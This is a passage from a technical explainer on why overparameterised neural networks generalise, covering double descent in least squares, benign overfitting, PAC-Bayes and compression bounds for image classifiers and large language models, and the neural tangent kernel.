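Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, is simple enough to show where the peak comes from. Each of n training examples has p features, and its label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The features are independent and have variance 1, and r² is the sum of the squared true weights. Let γ = p/n, the number of parameters per example. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the risk, meaning the expected squared error without the unavoidable noise, as n and p grow in proportion:

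σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

This is an asymptotic result, but it closely matches their simulations with only 200 examples. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, it gives these values:

| γ | Bias² | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Variance causes the peak. When p is close to n, the training inputs barely vary in some direction. If they vary by only 0.01 there, fitting noise of 1 requires a weight of 100. The prediction for a new input that varies by 1 in that direction is then wrong by 100.

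Extra parameters reduce the harm that fitting noise does to predictions on new inputs. Suppose there is a single training example with k features, each +1 or −1, and a noise value of 1. Giving each feature a weight of size 1/k, with the same sign as the feature, fits the noise exactly. On a new input with independent random signs, the weighted features mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 features.

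The bias arises because the n training inputs span only n of the p directions, so the data contain no information about the true weights in the remaining directions. On average, a fraction n/p = 1/γ of r² lies in the directions the data cover, and the fit misses the rest.

For γ > 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the formula describes only the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent finds this solution if it starts from zero. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always such a combination, and only one exact fit has this form. Other exact fits can predict very badly. For example, adding a vector of length 100 that is perpendicular to every training input leaves the training error at zero but raises the risk to roughly 10,000.

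The formula also shows how more data can hurt, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies in detail. With 100 features, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 91 lowers γ from 2 to 1.1 and triples the risk. With 200 examples, the risk falls to 1.

### When the second descent goes lower

In this example, the second descent never reaches a risk as low as the first. Beyond the peak, the risk is lowest at γ ≈ 1.8, where it is about 3.5, and then rises towards 5, the risk of always predicting zero. Below the peak, the risk approaches 0 when there are many examples per parameter. Double descent alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the larger model.

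This can reverse when the label depends on features the model doesn't have, because adding parameters then also supplies missing information. In one case that Hastie and colleagues analyse, the missing features account for a fraction (1 + γ)^−1.5 of r². With the same r² and σ², the lowest risk is about 4.9 among models smaller than the one at the peak and 4.3 among larger ones, at γ ≈ 3.5. The gain is modest, and the risk rises again as models grow further.

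The second descent can continue indefinitely if the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, like a hundred imprecise thermometers measuring one temperature. Each new feature then helps to average out the noise. Hastie and colleagues show that in a model of this kind the risk keeps falling as γ grows, and that an exact fit is the best solution when γ is very large.

With the original independent features, an exact fit is never the best choice. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights, so it does not fit the training data exactly. With the best penalty, the formulas give a risk of about 2.0 at γ = 1.1, compared with 10.45 for the exact fit, and the peak in risk disappears.

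These results extend most directly to certain very wide networks that train almost like linear models, in what is called the neural tangent kernel regime. Hastie and colleagues caution that ordinary networks also learn their features during training, which could change the behaviour considerably.

### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be these variances. After setting aside the k largest, they measure what remains by two effective ranks:

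r_k = (Σ λᵢ)/λ_{k+1}, R_k = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with sums over i > k.

Both count the remaining directions, giving less weight to those with small variance. If a million directions remain and all have equal variance, both ranks are a million. If each variance is half the one before, r_k is at most 2 and R_k at most 3, however many directions there are.

Now let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least some constant times n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios tend to zero as n grows:

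- k/n, so that there are few important directions compared with examples
- n/R_k, so that there are far more unimportant directions than examples
- r₀/n, so that the unimportant directions don't have so much total variance that they hide the signal

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.00001. Then k is 10, R_k is a million and r₀ is 20, so the ratios are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.02. By direct calculation, fitting the noise exactly adds only about 1.1% of the noise variance to the risk. The solution matches each example's noise using a combination of the million low-variance directions that is almost unique to that example, so the fitted noise barely affects predictions for other inputs. The low-variance directions also act like a ridge penalty, shrinking the weights on the other ten by about 1%. With only 2,000 low-variance directions of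 the same total variance, fitting the noise would add roughly the whole noise variance.

The classifier that Nagarajan and Kolter constructed works in a similar way, since the noise it memorises hardly affects new inputs.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the theory from the sum of squared weights to other measures of weight size. It gives similar effective-rank conditions for them, using a form of uniform convergence restricted to exact fits. Much of the theory assumes Gaussian data, but *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that results for other data can be very different for some of these measures, including the sum of absolute weights.

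Benign overfitting is harmless only on average. If someone has labelled a picture of a seven as a one, a network that fits every label misclassifies that picture and probably some very similar ones. Low average error therefore does not imply any worst-case guarantee near mislabelled examples.

### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The conditions for benign overfitting are strict. If the variance in direction i is 1/i², for example, then r_k is only about k, so the number of important directions k has to grow in proportion to n and the first ratio does not tend to zero. Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign for a much narrower range of variances when the data have infinitely many directions than when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n.

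*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) describes an intermediate case, tempered overfitting, in which the error settles above the best possible level but below that of guessing as the amount of data grows. Overfitting is catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing or, for numerical predictions, if the error grows without limit.

A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example is tempered. Suppose there are two classes and someone has flipped 10% of the labels at random, in both the training and the test data. The best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of test labels. With unlimited data, the copying classifier is wrong whenever either the copied label or the test label has been flipped, but not both, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

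The paper's experiments suggest that practical neural networks are usually tempered too. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that test error rose steadily as they randomised more of the labels. A network can therefore generalise well despite fitting wrong labels, but correcting those labels should still improve it.

### Whether double descent contradicts older theory

Some researchers argue that double descent appears only because people measure model size badly. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their plot first adds leaves to a single tree until it fits the training data, then adds more trees. Curth and colleagues argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that this puts two kinds of growth on one axis, and that the second descent starts where the plot switches from adding leaves to adding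 trees. They find a similar switch in linear regression and boosting.

An alternative is to count effective parameters. In many methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the n training labels. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A model that always predicts the average label gives each label a weight of 1/n, so it has one effective parameter. A model that copies the label of the nearest training input puts a weight of 1 on that label and 0 on the rest, so it has n effective parameters.

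For the least-squares example, this count equals n times the variance divided by σ². It is 10n at γ = 1.1, n at γ = 2 and n/10 at γ = 11, so models past the peak become simpler by this measure as they gain parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports that for neural networks on CIFAR-10, the effective parameters used on test images also fell past the peak, although those used on training images kept rising.

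This removes much of the apparent conflict with the textbook rule, but the number of effective parameters doesn't determine the error either, because it doesn't account for bias. In the least-squares example, γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 both give n effective parameters, but their risks are 1 and 3.5 because their biases differ.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposes another measure, effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine. Among networks with almost no training error, it closely tracked test performance, even though the researchers calculated it from training data alone.

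Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that long-standing theory can explain double descent, benign overfitting and the success of very large networks. On his view, developers can avoid overfitting without excluding complicated functions, as long as the method has a soft preference for simple functions that fit the data. For instance, a polynomial of degree nine can be fitted with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The curve then stays close to a straight line when the data do, but can still bend when that is needed to fit them.

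Older theory can express such a preference. Before seeing the data, give every network f in the class a probability P(f), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. If each network gets a share of δ in proportion to P(f), the union bound gives, for all networks at once and with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The earlier bound, which came to about 19, gave every network the same probability. If training on the same 50,000 examples found a network with P(f) = 2^−10,000, the bound would be 0.26, no matter how many other networks the class contained. Wilson also points to more refined bounds of this kind that also fall during the second descent, because larger models can be more compressible.

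This seems to me a convincing answer to the claim that generalisation in large networks contradicts statistical theory. It is less complete as an explanation of why they generalise, because the bound is small only if training finds networks that P gives a high probability. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still write that neural networks generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain. They expect progress to come from studying the training process and the structure of the data.

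### Whether the preference comes from the optimiser or the architecture

Implicit bias is a tendency towards some solutions over others that doesn't come from an explicit penalty. In the least-squares example, it comes entirely from the optimiser. With 100 examples and 200 features, gradient descent from zero reaches a risk of 3.5. An exact fit chosen at random, with all weights between −1 and 1, would have a risk about 33 higher, because nothing keeps its weights small in the 100 directions that the data don't cover.

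For neural networks, many researchers suspect that stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, favours flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the training loss. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared small and large batches. By one measure, the large-batch solution was 11.8 times as sharp, and the generalisation gap differed by 1.61 percentage points. This small study doesn't show that flatness caused the difference. Flatness also varies between sets of parameters that give the same outputs. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output unchanged but can make the minimum much sharper.

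The architecture also matters. Inception and the three-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained both fitted CIFAR-10 exactly, yet their test accuracy differed by 33 percentage points. This difference is far larger than the one Johannsen found between batch sizes, but replacing the architecture is also a much bigger change than adjusting the batch size.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) remove the optimiser's preference for some solutions over others. They draw the parameters of a ReLU network with D layers of W units uniformly at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a given precision. They assume that a much smaller network, with d layers of w units, can compute the correct answers. If the labels are free of noise, they prove that the large network's error is, with high probability, at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors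 and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof compares two volumes in parameter space. The large network can reproduce the small one in a huge number of ways. In each layer, w of the W units copy the small network, and strongly negative biases switch off the rest, so the weights on connections from the switched-off units can take any value. With W = 1,000 and w = 10, 99% of the weights between layers are free, so networks that behave like the small one fill a comparatively large volume.

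Networks with a high error are much less likely to fit the data, for the same reason that a faulty network is unlikely to pass a long series of random tests. With enough examples, the volume of high-error networks that still fit the data becomes negligible compared with the volume of low-error ones.

The bound is less impressive once numbers are filled in. With W = 1,000, w = 10 and D = 10, the product wWD is 100,000. Even if the remaining factors came to only 10, bounding the error at 10% would take ten million examples, about as many as the network has parameters. The result for noisy labels is even weaker. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the bound levels off at around Wε. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% of labels wrong, that is 10, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

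The theorem shows that an architecture can favour simple functions without help from the optimiser. It leaves open whether gradient descent selects networks in a similar way, and the random procedure would be infeasible on a large network. Alexander and colleagues proved in 2025 that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, randomly chosen solutions that fit the data generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Gradient descent may therefore matter more for generalisation in wide networks than in deep ones.

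## Generalisation bounds that still say something about large networks

Textbook bounds are vacuous for large networks because they must hold for every network that training could have produced. A bound that depends on the trained network itself can be much smaller. Since 2017, researchers have used this idea to compute informative bounds for image classifiers with far more parameters than training examples, and for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of these bounds apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network rather than the one people use.

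### The PAC-Bayes bound

The bound that gives each network f its own probability P(f) needs a list of separate networks. If the weights can take any real value, a single setting usually has probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by covering a randomised network. They use two probability distributions over the parameters:

- the prior P, which developers must fix before they see the training data
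- the posterior Q, which they may choose afterwards, such as a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights

The randomised network draws new weights from Q for every input. Let R̂(Q) be its average training error and R(Q) its average true error. For any P and any data distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every Q satisfies

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

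The left side measures how far apart two error rates are:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over parameters θ drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q concentrates on parameters that are improbable under P. Suppose the divergence is 5,000, there are 50,000 examples, and the training error is zero. The right side is then about 0.1. Since kl(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), the true error is at most about 1 − e^−0.1, or 9.5%.

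The proof shows why P must be chosen before the developers see the sample. For one fixed network, the average of exp(n kl(R̂‖R)) over random samples is at most 2√n. The same is true if we also average over networks drawn from P, provided that P doesn't depend on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average over P is therefore at most 2√n/δ on the developers' sample. It follows that the average of n kl(R̂‖R) over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). If developers could set P equal to Q after training, the divergence would be zero, and the bound would imply a low error even for a network that had memorised random labels. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

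For Gaussian distributions, the KL divergence is a sum over the weights. Suppose P gives a weight a standard deviation of 1 around its starting value, and training moves the weight by 1. If the network still works when this weight has noise of 0.1, the weight contributes about 2.3 to the sum. If it tolerates only 0.001, it contributes 6.9. A weight that stays at its starting value and tolerates noise of 1 adds nothing, so unimportant parameters don't loosen the bound. But for a network with a million weights to have a total of 5,000, the average contribution must be only 0.005 per weight.

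### The length of a compressed network

If Q puts all its probability on a single network f, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(f)). Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, use this to turn any compression method into a bound. Developers fix a way of encoding networks as strings of bits, and give a network with a K-bit code a prior probability of about 2^−K. KL(Q‖P) is then K ln 2, plus about 50 to allow for any length up to 2⁷² bits. In the simpler square-root form of the bound, ignoring the extra 50, the gap is at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n). This is the textbook formula for a class of 2ᴷ networks, except that K is now the length of one network's code.

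For a network that compresses to 800,000 bits (100 kilobytes), at 95% confidence, this gives:

| Training examples | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.35 |
| 1.28 million | 0.47 |
| 1 billion | 0.017 |

The first value is vacuous, while the last is 1.7 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same bound as a small one if both compress to the same length. The kl form is tighter when the training error is low. With no training errors, it gives an error bound of about 35% for 1.28 million examples and less than 0.06% for a billion.

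Unlike the textbook bounds, a compression bound can be small for true labels and large for random ones. There are 10^50,000 ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, and each needs a different network to fit it exactly. Most of these networks need codes of at least about 166,000 bits, because there aren't enough shorter codes. Entering that length into the kl form gives a bound of 1 − 1/10, or 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing. Zhou and colleagues also found experimentally that networks that overfit more need more bits.

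### Results for images

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) produced the first informative bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes and trained networks in the usual way. They then minimised the PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent to find a Gaussian Q around the trained weights that had low training error and stayed close to P. Their bounds on the true error ranged from 16% to 22%, while guessing would give an error of 50%. Bounds computed from held-out data were around 3%.

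These figures apply to the randomised network. The theorem doesn't separately bound the error of the trained network, which is only one of the networks that could be sampled. The result supports the weaker conclusion that training found a region where most nearby networks also work. This makes the role of flat minima precise, because flatness lowers the bound only if the region is also close enough to the prior.

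Zhou and colleagues compressed trained networks with existing methods, which set many weights to zero and restrict the others to a short list of values. Adding noise to the remaining weights reduced the effective compressed length further. On MNIST, the bound on the error was about 46% for a network with an error of about 1%. On ImageNet it was 96.5%, which is informative only because guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. The bounds cover the compressed network with noise in its weights, not the original.

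Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained a bound of about 2.3% on MNIST for a randomised network with a test error of about 1.4%. They trained the prior on part of the data and calculated the bound on the rest, which is valid because the prior doesn't depend on those remaining examples. But if Q equals such a prior, the divergence is zero and the result is almost an ordinary test-set bound. A bound tightened this way explains less about why the first stage of training generalised.

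Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, bound the error of the trained network itself, without adding noise or compressing it. They divide the training data into five parts and train another network on four of them. For each held-out image, they find the most similar training images according to this second network's last hidden layer, and take the majority label. The final network can be wrong only if at least one of three things happens:

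- the majority label is wrong
- the second network disagrees with the majority label
- the final network disagrees with the second one

Adding upper bounds on the three probabilities gives a bound for the final network. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100.

| Source | Data | Bound | Test error | Guessing | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
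| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 16–22% | about 3% | 50% | Network with random weights |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 46% | 1% | 90% | Compressed network with noise |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | 2.3% | 1.4% | 90% | Network with random weights |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 4.3% | 90% | Trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 44.6% | 19.4% | 99% | Trained network |

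The last two results are closer to testing than to the other bounds. Göring and colleagues use the 10,000 standard test images, without their labels, to compare the final network with the second one. With the labels, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the CIFAR-10 error at about 5.7%, compared with 12.4%. Testing the second network directly on its held-out images should also give a tighter bound than using the majority label.

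The extra step is more useful for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues varied the width of a network on CIFAR-10, the majority label became steadily more accurate. The double descent peak appeared only in the disagreement between the majority label and the network, which suggests that the last layer was not using what the earlier layers had learned. In another experiment, they penalised networks for representing images of the same class similarly. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance. They conclude that this similarity causes generalisation, although the penalty may have changed other things too.

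Bounds based on the size of the weights have also improved. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) gives a bound based on how far training moved each hidden unit's incoming weights, multiplied by the size of the unit's outgoing weights and summed over all units. This sum, called a path norm, replaces the product of layer norms in many earlier bounds. The bound grows only logarithmically with the network's width, and Lei and Xie report values below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks. It applies to the trained network, but only if the network has a single hidden layer.

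### Unbounded loss and dependent tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous. The usual proofs fail here because the loss has no upper limit, since it tends to infinity as the probability tends to zero, and because the tokens in a text aren't independent.

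Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve the first problem by smoothing the predictions. They mix the model's probabilities p with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

(1 − α)p + α/V.

Smoothing with α = 0.01 gives every token a probability of at least 0.01/50,257, so the loss can't exceed about 22.3 bits. It raises the loss on any token by at most 0.015 bits. The bound multiplies its square-root term by the range of the loss, which would be 1 for an error rate.

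For the second problem, Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example and assume that documents are independent. But a collection with billions of tokens may contain only millions of documents, so the model must compress extremely well. They train a version of GPT-2 by changing only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into adjustments to the 124 million weights. The code needs to contain only this list, because a computer can regenerate everything else from a random seed.

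This gave a bound of 12.12 bits for the compressed model. A 12.12-bit loss is equivalent to choosing among about 4,450 equally likely tokens, and the model often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits on new text, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but its bound was 70.76 bits. The compressed models' bounds improved slightly with size, to 12.01 bits for 849 million parameters. Lotfi and colleagues say this disproves the claim that larger models are merely better at repeating their training data. That seems too strong, since these bounds apply to compressed models that are weak substitutes for the models the claim is about.

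### Counting every token

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, count every token as an example even though tokens depend on each other. At each position, they keep the preceding text fixed and imagine redrawing the next token from the distribution of real text. For a fixed model, the expected loss on the redrawn token minus the loss on the actual one averages zero, whatever came before. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits how far this total is likely to drift and gives a bound of the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, with n equal to the number of tokens.

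Developers can then use much milder compression. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated published LLaMA 2 models, already stored at about 2 bits per parameter, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 14.97 |

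These bounds cover smoothed, quantised models that write good text. The bounds get worse as the models get larger because the amount of data is the same for each model. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model takes 140 billion bits, which adds roughly 4 bits to its bound, compared with about 1.4 bits for the smallest model.

The researchers also computed such bounds for Markov chains, which predict each token from counts of what followed the previous few, to check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies. On data like GPT-2's training data, no Markov chain had a bound below 10.5 bits, while a quantised GPT-2 reached 7.6. Chains that used more context had worse bounds because they stored more counts.

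The guarantee is narrower than the document-level one because it covers new tokens only when they follow text already in the sample. If the preceding text always determined the next token, drawing again would return the same token, and a model that had memorised the sample would satisfy the bound. Lotfi and colleagues answer that real text usually allows many continuations, especially at the start of a sentence. They also report a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the quantity they bound and GPT-2 models' accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 came in only four sizes, and almost anything that changes steadily with size would correlate well across them.

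### Bounds that tighten with scale

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, let the data grow with the model. For a given amount of computation, training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter. If the compressed model uses b bits per parameter, its complexity per token is then about

C = (b ln 2)/20,

regardless of its size. Finzi and colleagues also replace Azuma's inequality with one that takes into account how much the losses vary. The main term in the bound then grows in proportion to C instead of √C, which is an improvement because C is well below 1.

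They give a typical example with a vocabulary of 50,000 and b = 3, which makes C about 1/9. The loss here is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The bound on the gap has four parts:

| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity, C ln V | 1.22 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Loss of accuracy from quantisation | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8. With a training loss of about 2, the bound comes to 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing.

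The researchers tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and saved copies from during training. They quantised the models to 4 bits per parameter and left out the largest, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantise properly. The bound fell as the models grew, but much of this fall reflects the lower training loss of larger models. Only the smaller terms of the gap shrank, while the complexity and smoothing terms, which make up most of it, stayed the same.

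Finzi and colleagues argue that the complexity term should shrink too, because a model's information content grows more slowly than its size. Suppose two people start with identical untrained models. One sends the other a text, token by token, and both train on each token as it arrives. At the end, both have the text and the trained model. The message is longer than if both had started with the trained model, and the difference estimates how much information training put into the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It would fall below the complexity given by 4-bit quantisation at between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

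This estimate is less reliable than counting the bits in a file, because the calculation subtracts the length of the text when encoded with the trained model, and a shorter encoding might exist. In that case, the model contains more information than estimated. The argument also takes the shape of the training curve as given, without explaining why language models learn at that rate.

### Limits on tight bounds

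In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar and colleagues proved that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training data and the trained network can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Overparameterised here means roughly that the possible problems are so varied that no algorithm could learn all of them from n examples.

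To see the difficulty in a simplified case, suppose there are 100,000 equally probable images, and a network correctly labels the 50,000 in its training set. In one world, it is also right about all the others, so its true error is zero. In a second world, it is wrong about all the others, so its true error is 50%. The training data and the network are the same in both worlds, so a bound computed from them is too. If the bound is valid in the second world, it is at least 50 percentage points too high in the first.

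Gastpar and colleagues proved that using knowledge of the training algorithm in a bound doesn't remove the problem if the algorithm performs well on certain distributions. An algorithm that learns nothing and always guesses is easy to bound tightly because its error is always the same.

The theorem is consistent with the results for LLaMA and ResNet-50, because a bound can be tight on some problems and loose on others. Researchers who want tight bounds for real networks can also assume that real data never come from worlds like the second one. But they must state and defend that assumption, whereas PAC-Bayes and compression bounds hold for every distribution.

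In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), Zhang and Louis cast doubt on whether a bound too loose to predict the error can still rank networks correctly. They found that small changes in training that hardly affect a network's performance can greatly change many common measures. For instance, whether the path norm rose or fell as the training set grew could depend on the learning rate. This matters for bounds like Lei and Xie's, which use a version of the path norm, although Lei and Xie measure weights from their starting values.

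These bounds are fragile partly because many parameter settings compute the same function. Rescaling ReLU layers can make a minimum sharper and greatly change the weights' distance from the prior without changing the network's predictions. Noise in the weights causes a related problem. When Göring and colleagues added a little noise to a ResNet-18, its accuracy fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using its last hidden layer still reached 84%. A PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy network has to include the errors of its fragile last layer, even if the trained network doesn't make them. This fragility makes a change in a bound poor evidence that generalisation has changed, although the bounds remain valid.

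### Average loss and single inputs

Even a perfectly tight bound would limit only an average over inputs from the same source as the training data. For example, a model with an average loss of 4.28 bits could give the correct token a probability below one in a million about a fifth of the time, if its loss on the other tokens is close to zero. As with an error rate, these failures could all occur in one kind of text.

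A low loss also means only that the model predicts text well, including false text. When a model writes an answer, it continues from its own earlier words, which may differ from anything in the training data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover the quality of generated text.

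## What infinite-width and other limiting theories predict

As a network's layers grow wider without bound, training can become simple enough for researchers to calculate its result in advance. In the limit that is easiest to analyse, the network's internal features stop changing during training, which removes much of what makes real networks useful. Another limit keeps feature learning, and developers already use it to choose settings for large models. Both limits describe infinitely wide networks, so they apply to a finite network only as far as it behaves like an infinite one.

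### Good weights that training may not find

The oldest results about very wide networks are universal approximation theorems. A standard version states that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of that function everywhere in the region.

With a single input, each ReLU can change the slope at one point, so enough of them can produce any line made of straight segments. Ten equal segments approximate x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and a hundred reduce this to 0.000025. With many inputs, the same approach can need an impractically large number of units. Splitting the brightness range of each of 784 pixels in half already gives about 10²³⁶ pieces.

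The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that training finds them. Suppose a single unit, ReLU(wx + b), is trained to match the target function x for x between 0 and 1. Setting w = 1 and b = 0 matches it exactly. But if training starts at w = b = −1, the unit outputs zero for every x, and small changes to w and b don't affect the output, so gradient descent never changes them. The theorem also doesn't distinguish weights that generalise from weights that don't.

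### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what gradient descent finds when a network is extremely wide. Their analysis leads to a linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes with each parameter. The approximation is linear in θ but can still be a complicated function of x.

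Suppose the output for a training input x′ is too high by e. With the loss ½e², a gradient step of size η changes θ by −ηe∇f(x′; θ₀). The output for any other input x then changes by −ηe K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly training on x′ affects the answer for x.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network for which the kernel is easy to calculate:

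f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x).

The network has m units. Each aᵣ is fixed at +1 or −1 at random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵣ. The kernel is x · x′ multiplied by the fraction of units that are active on both inputs. For inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, this fraction tends to (180° − φ)/360° as m grows. The limiting kernel is therefore ½ for identical inputs, 1/6 for inputs 60° apart and 0 for perpendicular ones.

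The kernel stays almost fixed during training because tiny movements across many units are enough to change the output. If each of the m units moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With a million units, each needs to move by only about 0.001. A ReLU can switch between active and inactive only if its input was already about that close to zero, and fewer than one in a thousand are. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for networks of any fixed depth with smooth activation functions, the kernel approaches a limit given by an explicit formula as width grows, and stays there for any fixed training time. The formula depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights.

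With a fixed kernel, the training errors r follow a simple equation,

dr/dt = −Kr,

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. For two inputs 60° apart, the error they have in common shrinks as e^(−2t/3), and the difference between their errors shrinks as e^(−t/3). Training therefore learns some patterns sooner than others, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a reason to stop training early when the labels are noisy.

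If the network's outputs start at zero, its final prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and y contains the labels. This method is called kernel regression. If the two inputs have labels 1 and 0, the prediction halfway between them is 0.54, and nobody needs to train a network to find it. The result is also the minimum-norm solution from the least-squares example, with the parameter gradients as features.

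### How wide a network the proofs require

Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives the training error of their network to zero, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, if the width is at least of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. For 50,000 examples, n⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. With δ = 0.05, the other factors multiply this by at least 128,000, because λ₀ is at most ½ for this network. The required width is so large partly because the proof keeps every unit within a distance of order δλ₀/n² of its initial weights, so that few ReLUs switch on or off.

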